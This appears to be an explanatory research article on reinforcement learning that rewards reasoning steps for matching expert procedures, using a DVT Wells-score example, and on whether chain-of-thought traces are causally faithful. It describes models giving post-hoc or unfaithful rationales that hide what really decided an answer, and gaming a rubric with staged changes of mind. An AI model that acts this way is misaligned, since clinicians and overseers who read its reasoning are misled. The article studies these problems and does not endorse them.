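# Training AI reasoning to follow expert procedures, and testing whether the written reasoning reflects the decision

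## Reasoning traces, rewards and what "faithful" means

Large language models generate text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and many now write out their reasoning before answering. Developers can train this reasoning to resemble how experts make decisions. They score the model's written steps against an expert procedure (a rule of thumb, guideline, checklist or worked solution) and adjust the model to make high-scoring text more likely. Much of this work concerns mathematics and medicine.

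Written reasoning is useful to anyone who has to check a decision. A doctor, for example, can read the steps and judge whether they are sound. But training acts on the text, which may have little to do with how the model arrived at its answer.

### The reasoning trace

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text a model writes between the question and its final answer. In *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a model receives a query q and a prompt p, produces a sequence of steps C = (c₁, c₂, …, c_T), and then gives an answer a. *FaithCoT-Bench* uses a separate symbol, R, for the model's internal reasoning, which nobody can observe directly.

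The written reasoning, C, can help the model reach its answer. Every token the model writes becomes input for the next one, so it can keep an intermediate sum on the page, as a person does with scratch paper. But the network also does a lot of computation that never appears as text, and on an easy question it may have settled the answer before the first step. A trace that merely justifies a settled answer is a post-hoc rationalisation. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, found signs of this in five small models. On most of their two-choice tasks, they could predict the final answer from the network's internal activity before the trace began. Prediction worked least well on logical deduction, where writing out the steps also improved accuracy most.

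### How reinforcement learning changes a model

In supervised fine-tuning, a developer supplies example texts and trains the model to reproduce them word by word. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, writes several responses to a question. A checking program or a second model gives each response a score, called the reward. The training algorithm then raises the probability of the tokens in high-scoring responses and lowers it for the rest. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes this as a decision problem in which the state is the question plus all tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the aim is to maximize the expected total reward. Whether the reasoning steps are true or sensible matters to this aim only to the extent that it affects the reward.

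A common algorithm for this is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It compares each response with the others that the model wrote for the same question. The result of the comparison is the advantage:

A = (r − mean) / std

Here r is the response's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are computed over the group. Suppose the model answers a question four times and the checker scores the answers 1, 0, 0, 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1, +1. (This standard deviation divides by the number of responses. Dividing by one fewer gives advantages of ±0.87, which changes the size of the update but not its direction.) Every token in a response gets that response's advantage as its weight. Two further terms keep training steady by limiting how far one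 update can move the policy and penalizing drift from a reference copy of the model.

Because the comparison is relative, a rare success gets a large advantage. If one response in eight is right, its advantage is about +2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. Such updates may improve the model more narrowly than they seem to. In *DeepSeekMath*, training a 7-billion-parameter model raised the accuracy of a majority vote over many answers, but not the chance that at least one of those answers was right. The model had become more reliable at giving right answers it could already produce.

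If all four responses fail, the rewards are 0, 0, 0, 0. Each equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the question. (The standard deviation is zero too, so software has to set the result to zero by rule.) The same happens when all four succeed. With a success rate p and G independent samples, the chance of a group in which all responses score alike is

pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ

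*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) works through the case of p = 0.1 and G = 8, where the first term is negligible and the second is 0.9⁸, or 0.43. A question that the model gets right once in ten tries therefore yields no update 43% of the time. At a success rate of 0.05, the figure is 66%. So the most updates are lost on hard questions, where the model has the most left to learn.

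In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) prove more generally that when k of G answers are right, a single GRPO update has a direction, from the wrong answers towards the right ones, and a multiplier equal to the standard deviation of the group's rewards, √(k(G − k))/G. In a group of eight, the multiplier is 0.5 when four answers are right, 0.33 when one is, and zero when none or all are. Applying the formula to recorded solve rates for 215,608 Big-Math problems, they estimate that 44% of groups of eight give no signal because the answers are all right or all wrong.

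### Outcome rewards and process rewards

The rewards described so far are outcome rewards, which depend only on the final answer. A process reward depends on the steps in the trace. The score for a step may come from a step grader, which is a model trained to score steps, or from a judge model that applies a rubric. A rubric is a list of criteria that can be checked separately.

*DeepSeekMath* describes GRPO with outcome rewards and with process rewards. In the process version, a grader scores every step of every response, and the algorithm normalises all those scores together. A token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and the steps after it. For example, if four responses of two steps each all end in a wrong answer, the grader might give 1 to the first step of one response and 0 to the other seven steps. After normalisation, the good step scores +2.65 and each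 of the others −0.38. Tokens in the good first step get an advantage of 2.65 − 0.38 = +2.27, while tokens in the other first steps get −0.76. The process reward therefore makes the model more likely to produce the good first step, even though that response failed, whereas an outcome reward would have given every token an advantage of zero.

Bansal and colleagues saw the effect of finer scores when they trained a small model to rewrite search queries, though they graded whole responses rather than steps. Scores varied within only 6.5% of groups under an all-or-nothing reward and within 44% under a graded reward built partly on expert judgement, so more than half the groups still gave no signal.

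All-fail groups are therefore one reason to want step rewards, but not a decisive one, because easier remedies exist. Trainers can draw more samples per group. At a success rate of 0.1, increasing the group to sixteen samples cuts the all-fail share from 43% to 19%. Trainers can also discard groups whose answers are all right or all wrong and sample again. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) proposes dropping the comparison within the group and giving every right answer +1 and every wrong one −1.

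None of these remedies addresses a second problem, assigning credit within a response. An outcome reward gives every token the same advantage, so if a model makes a mistake in its third step but still reaches the right answer, training reinforces the mistake. A process reward can give that step a lower score. Training methods often combine the two rewards. *FaithMed* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a project on medical reasoning, adds the outcome advantage to a step advantage multiplied by 0.05. The outcome advantage dominates in a group with mixed results, but only the small step term remains when every response fails.

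### A running example: the Wells score

In an invented example, a model reads a patient's notes and judges whether the patient may have a deep vein thrombosis (DVT), a blood clot in a deep vein, usually in the leg. The expert procedure is the Wells score. NICE, which publishes clinical guidelines for the health service in England, recommends the two-level version below. The last column describes the invented patient.

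| Clinical feature | Points if present | Invented patient |
|---|---|---|
| Active cancer | +1 | No |
| Paralysis, weakness or recent plaster cast of a leg | +1 | No |
| Three or more days in bed recently, or major surgery under anaesthetic in the past 12 weeks | +1 | No |
| Tenderness along the deep veins | +1 | Yes |
| Whole leg swollen | +1 | No |
| Calf at least 3 cm larger than the other | +1 | Yes (4 cm) |
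| Pitting oedema (swelling that keeps a dent) in the affected leg only | +1 | Yes |
| Visible surface veins that are not varicose | +1 | No |
| Earlier documented DVT | +1 | No |
| Another diagnosis at least as likely as DVT | −2 | No |

Two points or more means "DVT likely", and one or less means "DVT unlikely". The patient scores three. If DVT is likely, the guideline recommends an ultrasound scan of the leg, within four hours if possible. If it is unlikely, the guideline recommends a blood test for D-dimer, a protein whose presence can indicate a clot.

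NICE's *Quality statement 3* (2013) describes the score as a prediction of probability, so it does not settle whether there is a clot. The last item also requires judgement, because the clinician must weigh DVT against other possible explanations for the leg symptoms.

### Four properties of a trace

Suppose the model writes a trace for this patient. It goes through the ten items in order, cites the tender veins, the 4 cm difference and the oedema, awards three points, finds no better explanation, compares 3 with the threshold of 2, and concludes that a clot is likely. The scan then shows a clot. A reader could ask four questions about this trace, and the answers can differ.

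*Is it correct?* In this case the answer is correct, because it agrees with the scan. But applying the Wells score flawlessly often leads to a wrong answer. In *Development and internal validation of a simple clinical score*, a study of 1,312 emergency outpatients, doctors confirmed a clot in 30.8% of the patients whom the score rated likely and 8.2% of those it rated unlikely. A model that answered "clot" for every likely rating would have been wrong for more than two-thirds of those patients.

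The trace follows the expert procedure, the Wells score, item by item. Another trace might reach the same answer from the generalization that a swollen, tender calf usually means a clot. Its answer would be correct in this case, even though it didn't follow the Wells score.

*Does the evidence support it?* This property is called evidence grounding. The trace has it because each point rests on a finding in the notes. If the model had added a fourth point for an earlier DVT that appears nowhere in the record, the trace would still have the form of the procedure and reach the right answer, but it would contain an invented fact.

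*Does it report what led the model to its answer?* This is causal faithfulness, and we can't establish it by reading the trace. Suppose the model answers "likely" when the family doctor's referral note ends with "almost certainly a clot". If we delete that remark and keep every finding, the model answers "unlikely". If we restore the remark and change the findings so that the legs match and nothing is tender, the model still answers "likely". The answer came from the doctor's remark. The original trace never mentions the remark, even though it is correct, well grounded and applies the Wells score perfectly.

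A trace can contain steps that affect the decision and still omit what decided a critical item. Suppose the patient also has a patch of hot, red skin, which makes a skin infection a serious rival diagnosis and the −2 item a close call. The remark might lead the model to reject the infection, and the tally might then really produce the answer, with 3 points where the other judgement would have given 1. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) covers this case by breaking faithfulness into four requirements: causal relevance, causal dependence, completeness and soundness. Completeness requires the trace to disclose every critical cause of the conclusion, so a trace that omits the remark fails it even if the model depended on every line.

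### Two senses of "faithful"

The standard reference for the causal sense is Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). They call an explanation faithful when it accurately reflects the model's true reasoning process. They distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. In their example, a judge sees a computer's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

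Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human readers cannot rate faithfulness, because anyone who already knew how the model reached its decision would not need the explanation. Readers rate plausibility instead. The same is true of a judge model that sees only the text. Because an explanation simplifies the process it describes, a determined critic will always find some input on which the two differ. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore treat faithfulness as a matter of degree and would rather ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given use.

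"Faithful" also has an older meaning. Research on text generation traditionally called an output faithful when the input supported it, as *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) notes. Many papers on training still use the word in this sense, which is evidence grounding. *MedCEG* (2025) has an "Evidence Faithfulness" criterion that gives full marks when every step is traceable to information in the case and none when the model has fabricated a key finding. *EvidenceRL* (2026) defines faithfulness as the fraction of correct predictions that are supported by evidence. In *FaithMed*, a judge model compares the steps with rubrics drawn from evidence-based medicine, for instance on whether the model appraised the documents it had retrieved and applied them to the patient. Zhang and colleagues report a 15.5% gain in these rubric scores and conclude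 that the reasoning became more faithful. It did become better grounded in evidence, but the scores don't measure whether the answer would have been different without the steps.

Better grounding is not evidence of better causal faithfulness. In the Wells example, a model trained with a grounding reward may learn to quote the calf measurement more exactly while the doctor's remark still determines its answer. A trace can also be faithful but ungrounded, as when a model invents a D-dimer result, relies on it and reports it in the trace. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) makes the same distinction for citations. If a model produces a statement from memory and then cites a document that supports it, the citation is correct but the document played no part in the answer.

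Correct answers can come with causally unfaithful reasoning, but it is harder to establish how often. Shen and colleagues had two specialists label over a thousand traces, and they judged 185 of the 790 with right answers unfaithful, as well as 204 of the 393 with wrong ones. The specialists agreed closely, but they were judging from the text, which Jacovi and Goldberg warn against. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) found the opposite pattern when they edited exam questions to delete the clinical concepts that models had cited. Of the cited concepts, 21% proved necessary to the answer when it was right and 40% when it was wrong. Part of that gap may only mean that wrong answers are unstable and change after any edit to the question. The two studies use "faithfulness" for different measurements, so their figures are not interchangeable.

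When a paper reports that training made a model's reasoning more faithful, the meaning of "faithful" depends on what the evaluators did. If they compared the trace with documents or case notes, they measured grounding. To get evidence about what caused the answer, they have to change something, such as a step, a finding or a remark in the referral, and see whether the answer changes, or else look inside the network. Such causal tests are still scarce in medicine. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) reviews the available instruments and identifies reasoning faithfulness as their clearest gap.

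## Writing an expert procedure down so that it can be scored

To reward a model for following an expert procedure, someone must first write the procedure down in a form that a program or a judge model can compare with a trace. The Wells score needs little work because it is already a list of ten items with points attached. Other procedures start out as a long guideline, a textbook solution or a habit that a specialist has never had to explain. The form chosen limits which mistakes the reward can detect.

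### Forms of expert procedure

A worked solution shows how an expert solved a problem from start to finish. It can contain an insight that no general rule would supply, and it is useful where there is no final answer for a program to check. For example, Mendes, Park and Ritter collected 669 Olympiad proof problems with solutions from a coach of the American team for *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation* (2026). But each solution covers only one problem, and a correct proof by another route may look nothing like it.

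A published guideline covers many cases and carries the authority of the body that issued it. But it is written for clinicians, who must interpret phrases like "severe symptoms" themselves. Some guidelines contain decision trees, which are easier to score. *MedGUIDE* (2025) uses 55 trees from the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an American alliance of cancer centres, to generate about 16,000 multiple-choice questions.

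A rubric breaks a judgement into criteria. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to educational testing and calls for criteria that are explicit, organised, independent of one another and verifiable. It distinguishes analytic rubrics, which grade several qualities separately, from atomic rubrics, in which every criterion is a yes-or-no question. A rubric can cover matters of judgement, such as whether a doctor took a rival diagnosis seriously, but two people applying it may disagree.

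An executable decision rule is a short program that always returns the same answer for the same findings, and it can show how the answer would change if one finding were different. If a procedure can be written as a program, it may not be necessary to train a model to imitate it. *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (2026) describes a system in which a language model extracts the patient's details from the records, a program applies the guideline's rules, and the language model writes the recommendation. This was more accurate than having the language model apply the rules itself. However, the system depends on inputs that the language model can extract reliably. For example, one item in the Wells score is whether another diagnosis is as likely as DVT, and the program that adds up the points cannot decide that.

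In a graph, findings, intermediate conclusions and the diagnosis are points, and a link between two points means that one supports the other. Scorers can use it to catch a trace that mentions every relevant finding but connects them wrongly.

### The Wells score as a rubric

The table below turns the Wells score into an atomic rubric and applies it to the invented patient, who scores three.

| Criterion | What meets it for this patient | Who can check it |
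|---|---|---|
| The trace decides on each of the ten items | Ten yes-or-no decisions | Judge model |
| Every point awarded rests on a finding in the notes | No point for an earlier DVT, which the notes do not mention | Judge model with the notes |
| Every finding that earns a point appears in the tally | Tenderness, the 4 cm difference and the oedema | Judge model with the notes |
| The trace names a rival diagnosis and compares it with DVT | For example, a calf strain, with a reason for thinking it less likely | Doctor, or judge model with a doctor's guidance |
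| The total equals the sum of the points awarded | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | Program |
| The classification follows from the total | 3 is at least 2, so "DVT likely" | Program |
| The recommended test follows from the classification | Ultrasound scan | Program |

The last three criteria apply to whatever points the trace awarded, right or wrong. Otherwise a single misread finding could make the trace fail four criteria. But scoring the criteria independently is lenient. A trace that invents an earlier DVT, adds its points up to four and recommends a scan fails only one of the seven criteria. With equal weights it would score 86%, so a developer who considers invented facts serious has to give that criterion more weight or set the whole score to zero when the trace fails it.

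The rubric can show that the trace compared DVT with a rival diagnosis, but not whether the comparison was sound or whether the answer really came from the family doctor's remark.

### How FaithMed refined its criteria

The Wells score comes with its items already chosen, but in FaithMed, Zhang and colleagues had to choose their own because the procedure was evidence-based medicine in general. Clinicians learn it as five stages: *ask* a clear clinical question, *acquire* evidence by searching, *appraise* the evidence, *apply* it to the patient, and *assess* the reasoning and the decision. The team turned these stages into a rubric as follows.

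1. Working with clinicians, they wrote 26 seed criteria in yes-or-no form.
2. A larger "teacher" model produced 300 trajectories, which are reasoning traces together with the searches made along the way. A judge model marked every trajectory on every criterion, which makes 7,800 marks in the first round.
3. They merged criteria whose marks had a correlation above 0.70 in either direction, rewrote those that did not apply to more than 80% of trajectories, and removed those that trajectories met more than 95% or less than 5% of the time. A language model did the merging and rewriting.
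4. They repeated the scoring and editing until no criterion triggered a rule. This took three rounds and left 15 criteria.
5. A medical expert reviewed the result and made the final edits.

A rubric for the Wells score can illustrate the reasons for the three rules. "Mentions the calf measurement" and "gives the difference in centimetres" would nearly always receive the same mark, so counting both would reward one behaviour twice. A criterion about plaster casts would rarely apply, so an editor might widen it to cover any cause of immobility. "States a total" might be true of every trace, in which case the model would learn nothing from it, because GRPO uses only the differences in score between responses.

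The final rubric has three criteria for each stage. Under *appraise*, for example, claims must match the passages they cite, and the trace must note conflicts between passages and state when a search has not answered the question. The rubric scores then served as step rewards during training.

These statistics measure how well a criterion separates one trace from another, not how much it matters to a patient. If fewer than 15 of the 300 trajectories had included some vital safety check, the procedure would have deleted the criterion for that check as too rare. The statistics also describe the teacher's behavior, so the procedure deletes a criterion that the teacher always meets, even if the smaller model in training often fails it. The clinicians at the start and the expert at the end could correct for these problems, but none of the three rounds compares the judge's marks with a doctor's.

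The wording of a criterion can also favour a style of writing. The "premature closure self-check" criterion, under *assess*, requires the trace to name a tempting hypothesis, find the clue against it and switch to a better one. A model fails this criterion if it considers only the right diagnosis from the start, but it can pass by writing a staged change of mind.

### Checking a rubric against expert judgement

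A rubric can look sensible and still rank responses in an order that experts would reject. Bansal and colleagues describe a way to check for this before training, with three steps called elicit, distil and validate. Their task, rewriting search queries, is much simpler than diagnosis.

An expert graded 100 pairs of questions and rewrites, chosen to include both good and bad ones. Each pair received a 0, 1 or 2 according to whether the retrieved documents answered the question. The expert explained each grade by scoring the rewrite on four qualities: keeping the user's intent, keeping the important names and dates, being specific, and being well formed.

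To distil them, the team put the four qualities into a prompt for a judge model, with descriptions of what earns 0, 1 or 2 and weights of 0.35, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.15. The judge's scores are halved and combined by weight. A rewrite with scores of 2, 1, 1 and 2 therefore gets

0.35 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 1 = 0.75

They validated the rubric by comparing these totals with the expert's grades for the retrieved documents. A good rubric should separate strong rewrites from weak ones, such as word-for-word copies of the question, and rank them as the expert did.

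The comparison is informative only if the judge has not seen the expert's grades. Bansal and colleagues call these grades held out, but they took the examples in the judge's prompt from the same 100 pairs, and they don't report how often the judge and the expert agreed. A stricter test would use 30 pairs to write the rubric and keep the other 70 for the comparison. Even then, if the judge agreed with the expert on 80% of the 70 pairs, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 90%.

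Experts can also vet the criteria directly. In *MedDialogRubrics* (2026), three experts vote to keep or delete each criterion, and it stays if at least two vote to keep it. This removes criteria that doctors consider wrong or irrelevant. It does not show that a judge model will apply the remaining criteria as a doctor would, so it cannot replace a comparison on graded examples.

For the Wells rubric, a developer could collect traces with known defects, such as an invented finding, a wrong total or an overlooked skin infection, and ask doctors to grade them alongside sound ones. If the rubric gives a trace with an invented finding a higher score than one with a small arithmetic error, and the doctors do the opposite, the weights need changing.

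### What expert writing costs

The largest efforts need hundreds of experts. For HealthBench (2025), OpenAI's test of how models handle conversations about health, 262 physicians helped produce 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations. The plan for *JHealthBench-L* (2026), which adapts the test for Japan, allowed 30 minutes to create a case and 15 minutes for each of two reviewers. The 80 cases came to about 80 physician-hours and 860,000 yen, or roughly 11,000 yen per case.

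The estimated cost per rubric depends on which rubrics and which work are counted. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), 20 clinicians spent 919 hours over five months and produced 3,108 accepted rubrics. At $100 an hour, that is about $29.50 per rubric, compared with $0.02 for one generated by a language model. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) reports the same 919 hours but counts 1,646 clinician-written rubrics, which would put the cost at about $56 each. The hours include training, reading the cases, choosing the best and worst notes, and confirming that the rubric scored them differently. The $0.02 covers only generating the text, so the saving is smaller if a clinician has to check it.

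Worked solutions to hard problems can cost far more. According to Mendes and colleagues, the price can reach $1,000 or more each. Because of prices like these, many projects have a language model do the writing, as the next two did.

### Extracting a graph from an explanation

*MedCEG* represents each case as a "critical evidence graph", the chain of links that leads from the findings to the diagnosis. Its developers built about 10,000 graphs from exam questions and published case reports that a small model usually got wrong. They had Gemini-2.5-Pro, a large general-purpose model, explain each case up to four times and kept the first explanation that ended in the right answer.

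Three other models then broke the explanation into triplets of subject, relation and object, such as "biopsy – confirms diagnosis of – invasive ductal carcinoma". A triplet entered the graph if at least two of the models had extracted it. Another model call found the node closest in meaning to the correct answer, and an algorithm kept only that node and everything that led to it.

The last step, transitive reduction, deletes any direct link A → C if the graph also contains the chain A → B → C. In the Wells example, it would delete "calf swelling → DVT likely", because calf swelling is already linked to that conclusion through the total score. The result is the reference graph, and MedCEG's training rewards traces for reproducing it.

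Deleting a direct link works well when the link merely skips a step, but a finding can support a conclusion in two ways. For example, surgery raises the risk of a clot by keeping the patient in bed and also by making the blood clot more readily. If the graph contains "surgery → bed rest → DVT", the algorithm deletes "surgery → DVT" and the second reason is lost. Working backwards from the answer can also remove the reasoning about rejected diagnoses. A sentence explaining why the patient has no skin infection is kept only if some link connects it to DVT, even though ruling out other diagnoses is part of the Wells score.

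The graphs also contain no expert's own account of the case. To check the explanations, the developers took 1,000 cases with a published source and had a language model look for the source's key reasoning in the explanations. On average, it found 82% of that reasoning. This supports the content of the explanations but does little to detect added material. The extraction prompt has the models insert missing "bridging" steps, such as a biopsy between a lump and a cancer diagnosis. An inserted step may be medically reasonable but may never have happened to that patient.

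### Turning guidelines into programs

*MedGuideX* (Shen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) converts guideline recommendations into code. Each recommendation becomes a function, Y = f(X), where X is a set of facts about the patient and Y is the recommended action. The function is a decision tree, and the conditions a patient meets on the way through it explain the result.

They began with 37,970 documents and kept 841 guidelines, most of them from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. GPT-5.4 extracted 4,750 candidate recommendations. The team dropped 827 that did not link a condition to an action and 127 near-duplicates. GPT-5.4 then drew a decision tree for each of the remaining 3,796 and checked the trees for gaps and unsupported variables. Of these, 2,800 passed. A conventional program translated them into Python, and 2,793 of the functions ran correctly.

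The functions can generate as many invented patients as needed, each with a known answer. For ordinary questions, the team ran a function on a full set of facts and had GPT-5.4 describe the path through the tree. They also wrote counterfactual questions, which hide one fact and change another. Suppose a patient has only tenderness and oedema, the Wells score gives "DVT likely", and the question hides whether another diagnosis is at least as likely. The model must infer that none is, because that would have subtracted two points and brought the total to zero. It must then work out that without the oedema the total would be one and DVT unlikely. The team kept only changes that altered the answer, and ended up with 4,963 ordinary and 5,028 counterfactual questions.

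Rerunning the functions reproduced every stored answer, which shows that the code is consistent but not that it matches the guideline. Shen, Cao and colleagues found an error in a rule on collecting urine from children: the program could recommend both a clean-catch sample and a catheter where the guideline specifies only a catheter. The error affected four of the rule's six counterfactual questions. The researchers did not estimate how common such errors are, and no clinician reviewed the full set.

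The programs were still useful for training. After supervised fine-tuning on both kinds of question and GRPO on the ordinary ones, a 9-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on four medical benchmarks rose from 53.3% to 58.9%. A control model trained on the same questions, with answers taken from the guideline text instead of the code, scored 2.2 points lower on one benchmark and 3.3 lower on another. Adding a judge's score for whether the reasoning was consistent with the guideline reduced the average to 56.2%.

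MedGuideX sometimes recommended the right action without stating the right rule for it. On guidelines absent from training, it recommended the correct action in 68.3% of cases, but two judge models accepted its stated path to that action in only 58.9% and 60.1%. Another language model had supplied the correct actions, so these figures measure agreement with that model, not with doctors. Two physicians preferred MedGuideX's explanations to those of GPT-5.0, by 36 judgements to 3 on completeness, but the team had picked cases that favoured MedGuideX.

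GPT-5.4 wrote the example traces from the program's path, so they describe exactly how the program reached its answer. A model trained on them learns to write similar text, whether or not it reaches its own answers the same way.

### What experts leave out

Experts write for readers who can supply missing steps themselves. Mendes and colleagues give the example of a geometry solution that relies on an angle being acute without proving it. Expert solutions also omit the false starts and corrections that a model may need to work through a problem. Direct fine-tuning on such solutions made models worse. A model can fill in the missing steps, but if it is shown the solution, it sometimes forces the derivation towards that result. MedCEG's bridging steps carry the same risk.

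More fundamentally, experts may be wrong about how they decide. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked, nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their choices by naming a plausible cause, without directly observing how they made them.

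A doctor who works through a checklist item by item has better grounds for saying how they reached a decision than someone choosing stockings. But a doctor may also suspect a clot at first glance and then fill in the Wells score, answering the doubtful item about other diagnoses to fit that suspicion. A model that reproduces the completed form agrees with the stated procedure, but may still reach its decision quite differently from the way the doctor did.

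This matters less than it might seem for the Wells score, because researchers can test how well the score sorts patients without knowing what any doctor was thinking. A rubric based on experts' explanations needs the same kind of test. Bansal and colleagues had one because their expert graded the retrieved documents. The grade measured whether a rewrite had worked and did not depend on the expert's reasons for liking it.

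## Rewarding steps that match an expert's solution

The simplest way to use expert solutions is supervised fine-tuning, but on hard problems this often makes small models worse. Several newer methods instead let the model write its own text and use the solutions to compute a reward.

### Why copying solutions fails

In *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, Deng, Hsu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 1,000 difficult problems with full reasoning traces. Its average score on competition mathematics fell from 24.6 to 16.6. Training on the shorter final solutions instead gave a score of 16.3. They attribute the drops to rigid imitation, in which a small model trained on a few long, complex examples learns their wording but little of their method.

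Mendes and colleagues saw the same overfitting when they trained this model on 417 competition problems that it had failed in 32 attempts. Fine-tuning on written solutions gave very high scores on those problems but made the model worse on new ones.

Their remedy is to have the model rewrite each solution in its own style before training. For models that already write long reasoning traces, two copies work together. One copy sees only the problem and proposes each token. The other also sees the expert solution, and it replaces any token that it considers too improbable. The rewritten trace can still contain forced steps, so the training loss has two terms:

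loss = D(student, full solution) − γ · D(student, results only)

D measures how far the student's next-token predictions are from those of a reference copy, and γ is a weight between 0 and 1. The first term pulls the student towards a copy that has read the whole solution. The second term pushes it away from a copy that has read only the key intermediate results, because that copy tends to jump from one result to the next without justification. Training this way with fewer than 1,000 solutions raised the chance of at least one right answer in 128 tries by up to 31%.

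### Supervised Reinforcement Learning

Deng and colleagues' own method, Supervised Reinforcement Learning, rewards the model for choosing the same next step as the expert. It works as follows.

1. A solution of N steps becomes N − 1 training prompts. Each prompt contains the problem and the expert's steps so far, and the model has to supply the next one. The last step is never a target.
2. The model thinks privately, in a marked-off passage, and then commits to a single step.
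3. A program compares the committed step with the expert's and returns a score.
4. GRPO reinforces the responses that scored above their group's average.

Suppose an expert's solution to the Wells example has four steps: list the findings, add up the points, compare the total with the threshold, and recommend a scan. This gives three prompts. The third contains the expert's list and total, and the model has to make the comparison.

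The score for a step is

R = 2M / T

where T is the combined length of the two steps and M is the length of the text they share. To find M, the program takes the longest run of text that appears in both steps, then searches for further matches to its left and right. If the expert's step has 10 units, the model's has 8, and 6 of them match, the score is 12/18, or 0.67. Identical steps score 1, and steps with nothing in common score 0. A response that breaks the required format gets −1.

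The reward depends only on the committed step. The private thinking doesn't have to resemble the expert's writing, so the model can draft and revise. GRPO still trains this thinking, because it reinforces whatever thinking came before a good match. Leaving the thinking unscored may also be a safeguard for people who monitor it, as "Deciding whether to reward reasoning that overseers will read" discusses.

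A graded score helps with questions that the model always gets wrong, because eight wrong attempts at a step can still differ in how closely they resemble the expert's. The method also discards prompts on which the scores hardly vary. Without this filter, the average was 24.7, practically the same as before training.

Text similarity is a crude measure of reasoning, as the Wells example shows. If the expert writes "DVT likely" and the program compares character by character, the opposite conclusion, "DVT unlikely", scores 0.91. "A clot is probable", which agrees with the expert, scores 0.29. In a longer step, one wrong word or sign lowers the score even less. Every prompt also starts from the expert's correct work, so the model gets no practice at continuing after its own mistakes.

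### What step matching achieved

Deng and colleagues report these averages for Qwen2.5-7B, using the same 1,000 problems throughout:

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 24.6 |
| Fine-tuning on full traces | 16.6 |
| Outcome reward | 24.5 |
| One similarity score for the whole solution | 25.9 |
| Step matching | 27.6 |
| Step matching, then outcome reward | 28.3 |

The outcome reward achieved nothing by itself, probably because the model so rarely solved these problems. It did add a little after step matching.

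The differences are small for the size of the tests. Each average combines seven scores from four benchmarks, including the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition. Each AIME edition has 30 questions, so when the model answers each question once, one correct answer is worth 3.3 points. With one attempt per question, step matching added one correct answer on the 2024 edition and two on the 2025 edition. Averaged over 32 attempts per question, however, the 2025 score fell from 7.5 to 7.1.

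The published table also seems to contain an error. The seven scores listed for step matching average 26.9, not the stated 27.6, while the other rows agree with their stated averages. This affects the comparison with R³, an earlier method that starts the model near the end of a solution and gradually moves the starting point back. R³ averaged 26.6, so step matching leads by either 1.0 or 0.3 points. The section "Checking whether more answers are right" covers whether gains of this kind hold across studies.

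The gains in programming were larger. Deng and colleagues split 5,000 successful records of a model repairing software into 134,000 single steps. They scored only the model's commands, not its commentary. They tested the trained model on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software faults. When given the correct files, the untrained model repaired 5.8% of the faults, a fine-tuned model called SWE-Gym-7B repaired 8.4%, and the model trained by step matching repaired 14.8%. When the models also had to find the files, the rates were 3.2%, 4.2% and 8.6%. SWE-Gym-7B started from the same base model but dates from 2024, before the 5,000 records existed, so some of its disadvantage may come from its training data.

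The "experts" in these experiments were stronger language models, DeepSeek R1 for mathematics and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for programming. Their solutions were written in explicit steps, and Deng and colleagues discarded any that did not fit the format. Human solutions could be harder to use this way because they often skip steps.

### Learning the reward from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from an expert's behaviour to a reward that would explain it. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning a Dense Reasoning Reward Model from Expert Demonstration*, apply the idea to reasoning traces. They train a second model, called a discriminator, to tell expert traces from those of the policy. For each token, it estimates the probability D that the text is the expert's. The reward for the token is

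r = log D − log(1 − D)

If the discriminator rates the expert and the policy as equally likely sources of the text, D is 0.5 and the reward is zero. At D = 0.8 the reward is +1.39, and at D = 0.2 it is −1.39. With an ideal discriminator, r is the logarithm of the ratio of the text's probability under the expert to its probability under the policy. The reward therefore favours text that the expert is more likely to write than the policy is, and it approaches zero as the two become alike. Training alternates between the discriminator and the policy, so the reward keeps changing.

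The test was GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems with solutions written by people. Qwen2.5-7B answered 71% correctly after training with the learned reward, compared with 67% after fine-tuning on the solutions and 88% after training with an outcome reward. The other three models did worse with the learned reward than with fine-tuning. One 3-billion-parameter Llama model scored 32% with the learned reward and 55% with fine-tuning. When a program can check the answers, as it can here, the outcome reward is clearly better. A learned reward would be most useful where no such check exists, but the experiments did not cover that case.

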